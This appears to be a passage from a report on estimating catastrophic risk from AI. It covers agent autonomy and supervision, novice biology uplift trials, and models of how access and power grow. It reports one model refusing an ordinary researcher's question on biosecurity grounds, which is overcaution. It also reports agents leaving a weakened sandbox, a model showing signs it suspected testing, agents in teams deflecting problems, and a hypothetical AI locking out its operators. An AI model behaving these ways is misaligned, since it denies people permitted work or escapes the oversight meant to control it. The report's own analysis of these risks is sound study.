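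METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In a separate review, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

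The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

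Horizons also appear to be much shorter in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR acknowledges that its tasks have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically.

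The relevant figure depends on the threat. Breaking into a computer is fairly close to METR's tasks, since an agent can easily check whether it has succeeded. Running a criminal organisation for a year is more like the messy work on which agents do worse. The required success rate also depends on the use, since an attacker who can keep trying can use a less reliable agent than the operator of a power station can.

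### How people supervise agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, examines how much autonomy people give the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises research, half of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth, without a jump at each new model. Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle.

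Autonomy can rise without any improvement in the technology. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. A risk estimate made on the day of a model's release could therefore be too low a year later, just because users have come to trust the model.

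Requiring a person to approve each step may have given less protection than it seemed to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful. A user who rejected 3 per cent of requests at random would stop only 3 per cent of the harmful ones, whereas a careful user could reject the same number and stop them all. The assessor therefore needs to know what share of harmful requests people stop, which a developer could measure by planting harmful requests in a test.

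There is reason to think the share falls with time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, the software decides which actions can go ahead without the user. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and has made it the default on several plans. The company has a commercial reason to like this result, since business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, but the result is plausible because a program doesn't get tired of checking.

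### Sandbox tests and teams of agents

Supervision matters most when an agent would otherwise go beyond its limits. Testers can measure how often this happens by putting the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and seeing whether it stays there. Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 used resources from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

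The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is good evidence that a more capable model doesn't have to break out more often, but weaker evidence that Mythos 5.2 would behave as well in ordinary use. Suspicion that it was being tested appeared in its outputs more often than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Even a low rate adds up over many opportunities. If the scenarios were independent, Mythos 5.2 would have a 79 per cent chance of leaving the sandbox at least once in 50 of them (1 − 0.969⁵⁰). The chance in real use should be much lower, because real sandboxes are stronger and most tasks give the model less reason to leave. But it isn't zero. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

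Teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent, even though their members could check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) examined why. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

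The finding matters for any estimate that counts reviewers. Suppose one agent working alone catches 80 per cent of dangerous mistakes. Two such agents checking independently would miss 4 per cent (0.2²). If each relaxed because of the other and caught only half, they would together miss 25 per cent (0.5²), more than the 20 per cent that one agent misses alone.

### Maven and nominal approval

The same doubt applies to people who approve a fast system's decisions. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, uses AI to help the American military identify targets. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

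The cause of that strike is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

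If a person approved every target, Maven was at the fourth of Feng and colleagues' levels, where the user is an approver. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers sharing the work around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each target, and two would have had less than three. Both cases would count as approval, but an officer with three minutes could do little more than confirm what was on the screen.

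Besides time, the person needs information that doesn't come from the system. An officer who checks a target against the same outdated record that the software used will repeat the software's mistake, however long the check takes. Mitchell and colleagues describe a case from 1980 in which people had such information. American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

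The officer must also be free to say no. Someone who expects punishment for delaying a strike may approve a doubtful target, even with plenty of time and good intelligence. An assessor can check for these conditions by asking how many proposals reviewers reject, how often those rejections were right and what happened to the reviewers afterwards. If nobody can answer, the cautious assumption is that the system is close to fully automated.

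### Systems that refuse

Autonomy can remove people who might refuse an order, but an autonomous system might also refuse, in some cases more reliably than a person. Soldiers may obey a criminal order because they fear prison or want to protect their families. An AI system doesn't face those pressures, and developers already train models to decline some harmful requests. The three officers in the earlier example together let an illegal order through 42 per cent of the time, so a system that refused 99 per cent of such orders would be much safer.

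This argument depends on who controls the training. A leader who planned a massacre could order the developer to remove the model's refusals, or remove them from an open-weight model without asking anyone. The people who give the order may also control the information the system receives, and could describe a crowd of protesters as enemy soldiers. A leader has to win over human soldiers one by one, but whatever makes one copy of a model comply may work on every copy. Refusal is therefore better protection against an ordinary user than against a government or the company that made the system.

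A system that refuses bad orders could also refuse a good one, such as an instruction to stop. People keep control if the system only declines to take part and lets them switch it off, though they lose its help. But if it acts to prevent what it judges to be wrong, for example by locking its operators out, a mistake in its judgement could lead to the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues fear. Autonomy can therefore lower the risk of misuse while raising the risk of loss of control in the same system.

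## Estimating access: how many people could use it to cause harm

To estimate access, an assessor starts with everyone who can obtain a technology, then narrows that group to those who have the money, materials and skill to cause a catastrophe with it. For misuse, the assessor must also estimate how many of those people would try.

AI systems have a very large number of users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The OpenAI and Gemini figures can't be added, because many people use both companies' products and one figure is weekly and the other monthly. The figures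 are also a poor measure of danger, because a person who wants a recipe counts the same as one who could direct an agent through a cyberattack.

### From users to attackers

The table works through an invented example for a tool with a billion users.

| Group | Share of the group above | People |
|---|---|---|
| Can obtain the tool | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Also have the money and materials | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
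| Also have the skill | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Would try in a given year | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

On these figures, someone would attempt an attack about once every ten years. If the number of users doubled and the shares stayed the same, the number of attempts would double. If a new version removed the need for skill, all 1 million people with the money and materials would be able to attack, and at the same rate ten of them would try each year.

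The shares are easy to get wrong because each one applies only to the group in the row above it. The last row, for example, should use the share of skilled, well-equipped people who would try to cause harm, which may be very different from the share of the general public who would. Counting individuals can also miss groups who could cause harm only by working together, such as one person with money, another with a laboratory and a third with the training.

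### Who would use it

Estimates of danger often leave out the people who would use the technology. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) argues that a tool can cause a catastrophe only when it is paired with someone who would use it, on purpose or by mistake. Torres compares two imaginary worlds. World A has many weapons that could destroy it, and almost everyone has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, which a quarter of the population can reach. World B is still more dangerous if its people are psychopaths and those of World A are peaceful.

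Suppose Worlds A and B each have 8 billion people. If nobody in World A would ever use a weapon on purpose, it has no willing attackers, however many weapons there are. In World B, 2 billion people have access, and if one in a million of them would use the weapon, there are 2,000 willing attackers. In real populations, some people would use such a weapon and others wouldn't, so access still matters. A group of a hundred million people almost certainly includes someone who wants to kill on a large scale, while a group of a hundred may not.

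The number of willing people also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016) considers who would press a "doomsday button" that would kill everyone. Anyone who pressed it on purpose would have to want everyone to die, including themselves. That rules out almost all states and political terrorists, who want to rule or change the world and need people in it. Torres lists apocalyptic sects, people with a private grievance against humanity and some environmental extremists among those who might press it.

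The list would be much longer at California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Al-Qaeda would not have pressed the doomsday button, according to Torres, but it killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. An assessor using California's threshold would therefore greatly underestimate the risk if they took their estimate of willingness from the study of human extinction.

Wide access can be dangerous even among people who mean well, because they can cause harm by accident. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in a decade. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one person presses the button is 99 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The example also assumes that every mistake is fatal to civilisation, whereas most real accidents do far less harm.

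To estimate the risk of accidents, the assessor should count people who might be careless or poorly equipped. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, predicts in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that AI will lead more hobbyists, newcomers and underfunded laboratories to work with dangerous biological materials at the edge of the usual safety rules or outside them. Few of them would intend harm, so a survey of terrorist groups would miss them.

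### Motive and ability

Amodei thinks the people most able to cause a catastrophe are currently among the least likely to want one. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the patience and skill. Amodei fears that AI will break this negative correlation between ability and motive by giving the loner the expert's abilities.

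Suppose that in a population of 100 million, 10,000 people are able to carry out a large attack and 1,000 have the motive. If ability and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If motive were ten times rarer among the able, it would be 0.01. A tool that made everyone able would raise it from 0.01 to 1,000. A factor of 10,000 in that increase comes from spreading the ability to more people, and a factor of ten comes from breaking the correlation between ability and motive. Amodei's worry would therefore hold even if ability and motive were unrelated.

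Past attacks are weak evidence for the correlation. Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who mailed bombs and avoided capture for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001; and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. All of them had motive and considerable skill. But successful sophisticated attacks will nearly always involve skilled people, because unskilled people who try tend to fail.

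Failed attacks give a better idea of how often people want to cause mass harm but lack the skill. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 shot 13 people dead. They had also placed large bombs in the cafeteria, but these did not explode. Torres notes that working bombs could have killed all 488 students there. Better technical help might have made the attack far deadlier.

A proper test of the correlation would compare how often able people attempt mass murder with how often other people do. One source for the first rate is *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an account of discussions among life scientists in Switzerland. The scientists pointed out that the tools of molecular biology had been available for years, yet they knew of only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters.

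A single case is hard to turn into a rate because nobody knows how many people could have done the same. If 10,000 people had the skill throughout the 17 years from 2001 to 2018, one attacker among them would be a rate of 1 in 170,000 a year, higher than the rate of mass shootings in the United States. If a million people had the skill, the rate would be a hundred times lower. People with the skill could therefore seem unusually dangerous or unusually safe, depending on how many of them there were.

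The correlation is probably stronger for people who act alone than for organisations. A sect or terrorist group can recruit people with training and give them a motive they did not have before. Aum Shinrikyo's members included trained chemists and biologists, and three of the four hijackers who piloted the planes on 11 September 2001 had studied in Germany. Amodei accepts that a focus on loners leaves out ideological terrorists, who are often willing to put in a lot of time and effort.

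Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who gain the ability to cause harm may not use it. A disease could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people, and an attack might take months of patient work. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people could carry one out. But he considers these reasons a flimsy protection, because motives can change and even a very rare motive only has to appear once among millions of people over several years.

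### How access and power rise together

As a technology gets cheaper, more people can usually use a given capability, while the most advanced users gain new ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how this happens in AI, using a model in which an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power for training and how efficiently that money turns into performance.

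Efficiency rises because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same result. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these improvements halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 1.83 times a year (1/2 + 1/0.75), so the cost falls by a factor of about 3.6 each year (2^1.83).

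That rate agrees well with the cost they give separately for training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, which fell from over 1,000 dollars in 2017 to 5 dollars in 2021. This 200-fold fall is a factor of about 3.8 a year (200^(1/4)).

The cost of training language models may not fall at the same rate, but the example shows how quickly cost could stop being a barrier. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to 100 million dollars to train. If costs fell by a factor of 3.6 a year, a model with the same performance would cost about 8 million dollars after two years, which a medium-sized company could afford, and under 200,000 dollars after five, which a wealthy individual could afford.

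Pilz and colleagues use the term "access effect" for this growth in the number of developers who can reach a given performance. The same gain in efficiency also produces what they call the "performance effect", in which each developer gets more performance for the same money. Suppose that a large company, a smaller firm and an individual each have a fixed budget. As efficiency rises, the large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability. The smaller firm can do so later and the individual later still, and by then the large company's models can do much more.

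An assessor should estimate access and power for the same date, because both change. At any date, a few organisations have the most powerful systems, and many more people have systems about as powerful as the leaders had a few years earlier. This delay gives society some time to prepare, for example by using the best models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The delay helps much less if an attack is hard to defend against. For instance, a better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker model designed.

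The leaders' advantage can also shrink. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends more on the task gains almost nothing. A particular attack may also require only a certain level of skill, in which case everyone who reaches that level is dangerous, no matter how far ahead the leaders are.

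### Open-weight models

Most people who use a model reach it through a company's website. Others download an open-weight model and pay only to run it, not to train it. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the best closed models. A capability that one company's customers have in January may therefore be available to anyone with suitable computers before the end of the year.

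The protection such a delay gives depends on how fast the technology is improving. AISI estimates that cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind would have about 41 per cent of the leading model's ability on that measure (2^(−6/4.7)). But an attacker may not need a model as capable as the leading one. If the leading model of six months ago could break into a hospital's network, an open-weight model that equals it today can do so too, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

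The lag also varies between tasks. In a small comparison on a researcher's blog, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), an expert graded several models' answers to one question about a clinical laboratory method. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85 per cent at their maximum effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent at a lower setting, as did Kimi K3 when run at that setting. DeepSeek's answer cost 5 cents and Opus 5's cost 2.15 dollars.

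A single question is weak evidence about the average lag, but the test also showed how safeguards affect access. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, though the question was an ordinary one for a researcher. The open-weight models all answered. For someone who plans to do harm, the lag that matters is between the best open-weight model and the best closed model that will still help, which may be much smaller than the usual estimates.

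### RSA-896 and the skill barrier

An AI agent can lower the skill barrier without changing the others. A case from September 2026 concerns RSA, a widely used form of encryption. RSA is secure because it is very hard to find the two prime numbers that multiply to make a given large number. Researchers measure progress on this problem with a public set of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020.

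The factoring record was then broken twice in 16 days, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, with its Devin agent. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number, with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and ran it on idle machines.

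Work like this would normally take programmers who understand both the mathematics and the chips. The agents supplied much of that skill, but not the machines. Weis said that 1024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. In the terms of the earlier table, people who have the machines now need less skill, but people without them still lack access.

The case doesn't show that a novice could do the same. Lu and Weis both worked at AI companies and had spare computers and good agents. Factoring also suits an agent unusually well, because anyone can check the answer instantly by multiplying the two primes. Someone in a biology laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, and still not know why.

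### Trials with novices

People have long predicted that biology would become easy enough for amateurs to be dangerous. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, quotes a 2003 article that began by saying the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". The paper also lists the idea that amateur biology could equip terrorists among the field's "myths". Because earlier predictions of this kind were premature, direct measurements of uplift are especially valuable.

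Three studies published in 2026 compared people who had large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, with people who did not. Only the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, took place in a physical laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices worked at computers. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked non-experts to write plans for attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

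| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Result | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work that modelled the production of a virus | Internet without AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Leading models of mid-2025 |
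| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts with little or no relevant training | Written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Internet search without AI | Confirmed uplift only for radiological attacks | A pre-release model, in a study published in July 2026 |

The first two studies used models from about the same time but set different tasks, which is the most likely reason their results seem to contradict each other. A novice answering a question on a screen can copy a good answer from a model, but a novice in a laboratory has to carry it out by hand and notice when something goes wrong. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something.

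Zhang and colleagues found that even in tasks done on a computer, the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. As models need less guidance, more people will be able to use their full ability, so a rise in autonomy can also increase access. Safeguards made little difference in this study, and almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

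Gupta and colleagues' results show why a study of uplift needs a comparison group. In all four areas, some AI-assisted plans contained instructions that graders rated as highly as an expert's. But in three of the areas, the researchers could not confirm that people with AI produced materially better plans than people with a search engine.

### What the null result shows

In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it completed the core tasks. A difference that small could easily be chance. This null result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

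The trial was probably too small to detect a moderate benefit, given how few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them a good deal. People with AI also got further on average and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

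Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The interval from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is compatible with a doubling but not a tripling. The two figures may also measure different things, since Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work.

The age of the models matters as well. In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). One task began with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as getting the plan right, and 12 of them completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked.

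The success rate for the practical part was therefore as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 out of 56). Many people failed at least partly because their plan was wrong, and the models often gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. Repeating the trial with these models might show a larger effect, though better plans would not help people who failed at the practical work.

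Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on the need for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn by doing, as a safeguard. The laboratory trial gives them some support, because 55 per cent of the novices without AI managed to keep cells alive, a task experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence of tasks, and participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

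Automation could make inexperience less of a barrier. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments, so the person making the request needs much less practical skill. But experts built the laboratory, people prepared its supplies, and some equipment failures needed human help, so for now its owners can decide who uses it. Turner notes the demonstrations do not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

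An increase in novices' skill would not raise the risk of catastrophe by the same proportion. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the laboratory trial's results came out. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure.

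The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3 per cent before they saw the results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. If a future trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, they would put the chance at 0.7 per cent. A success rate five times higher with AI would roughly double their initial estimate of the risk. This may be because much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who already have the skill, or because most novices who gain it would never want to use it for harm.

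## Combining the three factors into a probability

The more harm one use of a technology can do, the fewer people need access to it before a catastrophe becomes likely. Bostrom compares several imaginary weapons to show this. In "easy nukes", an ordinary person can make a bomb that destroys a city. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team also needs a year, but it makes a pathogen that could kill billions of people from a single release.

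Bostrom thinks that easy nukes or moderately easy bio-doom would devastate civilisation, but that most cities would probably survive moderately easy nukes. A technology could therefore devastate civilisation if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. The table shows why, using Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity (1.2 billion deaths) and invented figures for everything else.

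| Weapon | Deaths per attack | Attacks that would reach the threshold | Attacks a year | Average time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | 3 million | 400 | 500 | About 10 months |
| Moderately easy nukes | 30,000 | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 years |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | 2 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 year |

The 500 attacks a year would come from 5 billion adults who each had a one in ten million chance of attacking in a given year. Bostrom argues that some fraction of any large population would attack, out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what would happen. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He also assumes that states can't watch people closely enough to stop them all. For bio-doom, one organised group would be enough, and Bostrom points out that both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried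 to get nuclear and biological weapons.

Nobody knows whether any future technology will be this dangerous, and Bostrom treats the question as open. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such a technology is extremely unlikely. Nielsen finds the barrier to nuclear weapons smaller than he had expected. Electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about 50,000 dollars, and the weapons designer Ted Taylor thought anyone with the plutonium could easily make a crude bomb. Nielsen also argues that the danger depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a molecule could start a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems already deal with it.

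### Dangers that don't require wide access

Easy nukes and bio-doom are examples of what Bostrom calls Type-1 vulnerabilities. His other types don't depend on large numbers of people gaining the power to cause mass destruction.

| Type | Imagined example | Who does the harm | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few of the many people who could | Unusual motives |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A powerful actor, such as a state | Strong incentives |
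| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people, each doing slight damage | Ordinary incentives, such as money and convenience |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Whoever uses the technology | Nobody knows about the danger |

By the mid-1960s, each superpower had enough nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, to make striking first suicidal. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, access to nuclear weapons is no wider than it is today, but submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The side that struck first might then escape almost unharmed, so fear of being second could start a war that neither side wanted. An assessor would have to estimate each state's chance of attacking, which could change greatly in a single crisis.

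Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might turn ordinary matter into more of themselves. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment starts this process and destroys the planet. The chance appears negligible, but the analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it wouldn't, but if they had been wrong, a single government's test could have ended life on Earth.

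Incentives can also lead people to accept a risk they know about. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would build the bomb first.

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes transition risks, which occur once, from state risks, which accumulate for as long as they continue. If a test carries a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation and is never repeated, the chance of surviving it is 99 per cent, however much time passes. A 1 per cent risk every year leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century (0.99¹⁰⁰).

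### Sotos's model

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) gives a simple formula for a Type-1 danger. Sotos wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. He suggests that civilisations may develop advanced biotechnology and destroy themselves with it before they can settle other stars.

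The model has two quantities. E is the number of actors who could trigger a catastrophe, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that one actor does not is 1 − P. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. Repeating this for y years gives

chance of survival = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the value of y at which this chance is one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). For a small P, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, and ln(0.5) is about −0.7, so

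median survival ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to set E at 179,765. If P is one in ten million, the expected number of triggers is 0.018 a year and the median survival time is about 39 years. If P is one in a hundred million, the median is about 390 years. The number of surviving civilisations halves with each median survival time, so after 80 of them only about one in 10²⁴ would remain. Sotos concludes that biotechnology could end human civilisation within decades or centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about people's motives.

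Only the product EP matters when P is small. Nine states that each had a 1 in 500 chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year would also produce 0.018 expected triggers a year. The formula can therefore describe a few dangerous actors as well as a great many mostly harmless ones. However, states are much less independent than scientists in different laboratories, because they watch and respond to each other.

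The result is only as reliable as the estimates of E and P. A database of papers can be used to estimate how many people work with relevant methods, but not how many of them could make a pathogen that would end civilisation. P is even harder to estimate, because nobody has ever released such a pathogen. To simplify the calculation, Sotos also assumes that E and P stay constant, that the actors are independent, and that one trigger is enough to end civilisation.

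In an earlier model, individual releases were much less deadly. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, argued that any civilisation with the computers to build rockets will soon use them to decode its own genetics, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. According to Sotos, Cooper assumed 10 billion people, each with a one in ten million chance of releasing a pathogen in a given year, and calculated that civilisation would last about 8,000 years. Those figures imply 1,000 releases a year. If 8,000 years is the average lifetime, only about one release in 8 million destroys civilisation.

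### If access and power grow

Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* that E and P are unlikely to stay constant, because access and power tend to rise together. They use the distribution of wealth in the United States to estimate that halving the price of something triples the number of people who can afford it.

With 100 actors who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk takes about 100 years to reach 10 per cent and 3,000 years to reach 95 per cent. Shovelain and Turchin then keep the risk per actor the same but let the number of actors grow exponentially from one. The total risk rises from 1.4 per cent after 10 years to 98.7 per cent after 20. They call such a period a "dangerous decade". If each actor also becomes more dangerous, most of the rise happens within about two years.

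The paper is an unfinished draft with open questions about its own equations, and the ten-year figure is too short because the formula contains two errors. It multiplies the number of actors by 2.7 every two years, although the number is meant to double, and it applies each year's number of actors to all the earlier years, when there were fewer. With both errors corrected, the risk rises from 1.5 per cent in year 18 to 38 per cent in year 28 and 98 per cent in year 34, so the rise starts later and takes 16 years instead of ten.

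The main conclusion still holds after these corrections. If the number of dangerous actors keeps doubling, most of the risk falls within a short period, and a long safe period beforehand is no evidence that the dangerous one won't come. An error in P also matters less than in Sotos's model, which holds access constant. If P were ten times lower, the median survival time in that model would be ten times longer, but if the number of actors doubled every two years, the dangerous period would come only about seven years later.

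The model's weak point is its assumption that nothing interrupts the growth. It leaves out better vaccines and closer monitoring, either of which could lower P as access widens. Shovelain and Turchin themselves suggest that a smaller catastrophe might stop technological progress before a larger one becomes possible. When they put the draft online, they added a note explaining that they had stopped work on it in 2018. In the note, they maintain that accumulated risk grows faster than exponentially, but they now rank AI and warfare with billions of drones above other dangers.

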